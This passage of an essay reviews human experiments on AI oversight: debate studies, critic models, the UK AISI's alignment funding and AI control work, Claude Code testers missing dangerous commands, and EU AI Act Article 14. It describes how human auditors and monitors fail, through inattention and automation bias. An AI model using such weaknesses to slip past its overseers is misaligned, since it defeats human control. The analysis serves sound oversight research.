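Their second reply is that negative results are useful. If a method fails against today's AI, it will probably fail against a more capable one, so a negative result may be easier to trust than a positive one. Finding a failure early also leaves more time to try other methods or to slow down dangerous development.

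A method may fail because the experimenters carried it out badly. Short debates did not help people in Parrish and colleagues' experiment, but later researchers got better results with longer debates and with AI debaters. A stronger model might also write better research suggestions than the ones GPT-4 gave Recchia and colleagues' participants. A negative result is most convincing when people had good help and still failed because of a limit that better AI won't remove. A developer should still hesitate to use a method that has failed until somebody has shown that a newer version works.

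In reply to concerns about the pace of change, Irving and Askell wrote, "The algorithms may change; humans will not." They expected some lessons about people to outlast the methods that produced them. This is a good reason to study lasting features of attention and memory. For example, Mackworth's finding that people miss more signals the longer they keep watch still holds, though the radar sets that prompted it are obsolete.

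People's habits are less stable than their basic abilities. Raters in the experiments by Jain and colleagues became more accurate with practice. Someone who has used chatbots for ten years may trust them very differently from someone who first saw one in 2023. In the workshop proposal *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, Voudouris and colleagues ask how dealing with AI changes people's values, and note that earlier technologies have changed values many times. Experimenters therefore need to repeat studies of trust and reliance as people gain experience, even if the AI stays the same.

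Irving and Askell also pointed out that developers don't need people to be good judges of everything. If experiments show that people can't judge some kinds of question, developers can stop AI systems from answering them, or can wait and gather more evidence. They thought that in the long run, doing nothing would usually be safe. This may be true when developers are deciding whether to release a new model, but it is less true when an AI already controls something, because stopping halfway can also cause harm. A company with competitors may also find it hard to wait, and the advice is useful only if companies follow it.

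### Who pays for the research and who acts on it

The idea now has government support. Irving became chief scientist of AISI, which launched an international fund in 2025. According to AISI's *The Alignment Project*, the first round awarded more than £27 million to over 60 projects, in grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. The backers include public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, charities, and the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic. As part of the project, AISI and the research group FAR.AI held a conference to bring expertise from other fields into alignment research. Irving gave a keynote there on 28 October 2025, and *LessWrong* published it as *Bringing more expertise to bear on alignment*.

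The £27 million covers many kinds of alignment research, including computer science, so only part of it is available for experiments on people. AISI has closed applications and thought it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

AISI has a practical reason to fund such work because it studies AI control, which means limiting the harm an AI could do even if it were working against its developers. Automated filters look for suspicious behaviour, but AISI expects that a person will have to confirm any disruptive response. That person may be reviewing unfamiliar code and a stream of cases that are nearly all harmless. AISI wants trials of different auditing procedures, including ways to keep auditors attentive and to reduce the risks of giving them AI help.

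OpenAI's work on debate is the clearest case of a human experiment changing an oversight method. It led Barnes and colleagues to introduce cross-examination, and their discovery of obfuscated arguments led theorists to develop prover-estimator debate. In both cases, people taking part in debates exposed a problem that the original mathematical argument had not dealt with. The changes so far have been to research protocols.

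After the CriticGPT experiments, OpenAI said that it was starting to build similar critics into the process its raters use. To collect better data, Baig and colleagues recommend having raters discuss in pairs and keeping only confident ratings. Together, these steps raised agreement among safety researchers from 53% to 68%. Researchers were compared with those in the other discussion pair, so partners persuading each other cannot alone explain the increase. Higher agreement does not necessarily mean higher accuracy, however. When Carro and colleagues had people discuss debates in groups, participants became more confident but not more accurate.

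Anthropic has made auto mode the default in Claude Code, and testers in its experiment missed most dangerous commands. The company also had commercial reasons for the change, since users dislike constant requests for approval, so it is hard to tell how much the experiment mattered. Evidence of poor oversight also doesn't settle what a developer should do, since one company may give its overseers better tools and another may take them out of the process.

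Some developers adopt whatever saves money and cite experiments only when the results support that choice, but this problem affects every kind of safety research. Human experiments have an advantage because outsiders can often run them without access to a model's internals. Their results can also affect many decisions. Irving and Askell thought that aligning a very advanced AI might take thousands or tens of thousands of people, making millions or tens of millions of short judgements. At that scale, improving accuracy by one percentage point would prevent tens of thousands of mistakes.

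### Laws that require human oversight

Lawmakers often respond to the risks of AI by requiring a person to supervise it. In 2022 Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and argued that most people cannot do what these policies expect of them. They follow bad advice, override good advice and may add their own biases. Green also argued that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt flawed systems, because a supervisor is expected to catch the mistakes, and that the supervisor takes the blame when something goes wrong.

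Gaube and colleagues share much of this concern. Citing Green, they warn that people may sometimes be unable to oversee AI, and they describe an "illusion of human control" in which overseers are responsible for preventing harm but have no real power to do so.

Green proposed that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, and then give evidence that people can oversee it as the agency plans. He wanted the public to be able to review both the justification and the evidence. This would give experiments a direct legal role, because without a suitable test, an agency could not assume that its supervisors would be effective.

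Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret outputs correctly, disregard or override them, and stop the system. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that such rules barely address whether people can realistically do all this at each decision.

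The experiments give some grounds for that complaint. People who are aware of automation bias can still succumb to it. Warnings reduced over-reliance in Vicente and Matute's tests, and payment with feedback reduced it in Shaw and Nave's experiment, but neither eliminated it. A company could meet the awareness requirement with a training course and still have overseers who miss most errors.

Article 14 also has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Suppose each of them wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 4% of false matches. If they make the same mistakes, the second person doesn't lower the figure from 20%. Experimenters could measure where real pairs fall between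 these two figures.

Companies do not yet have to comply with Article 14. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that a new regulation has postponed the main deadline for stand-alone high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, without changing the Act's human oversight requirements. Some other high-risk systems have until August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, the Act is partly in force and will take full effect in 2028.

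The legal scholar Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU has only gained time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act requires too much of companies that make high-risk systems, while Green mainly objects that oversight rules require too much of the people who supervise those systems. Tests of oversight might help with both problems, because regulators could drop duties that turn out to do no good and keep those that help people catch errors.

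Anyone using such tests would first have to decide what "effectively" means. Gaube and colleagues set out three levels of effectiveness. At the lowest, a person can take over when the AI fails. At the next, the person detects bad outputs and decides whether to override them. At the highest, the person relies on the AI when it is right and intervenes when it is wrong, well enough that the two together do better than either alone. Experiments suggest that people and AI rarely reach the highest level, so a law that required it would rule out a great deal of human oversight, while requiring only the ability to take over could let through supervisors who almost never notice that they need to.

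Accuracy is not the only reason to keep people involved. Someone refused a loan or a visa may want a person to hear their objections and answer for the decision, even if that person makes slightly more mistakes than the AI would. Experiments can't determine how much that is worth, but they can show whether the person understands the case and is willing to overrule the AI, both of which are necessary for the hearing to be more than a formality.
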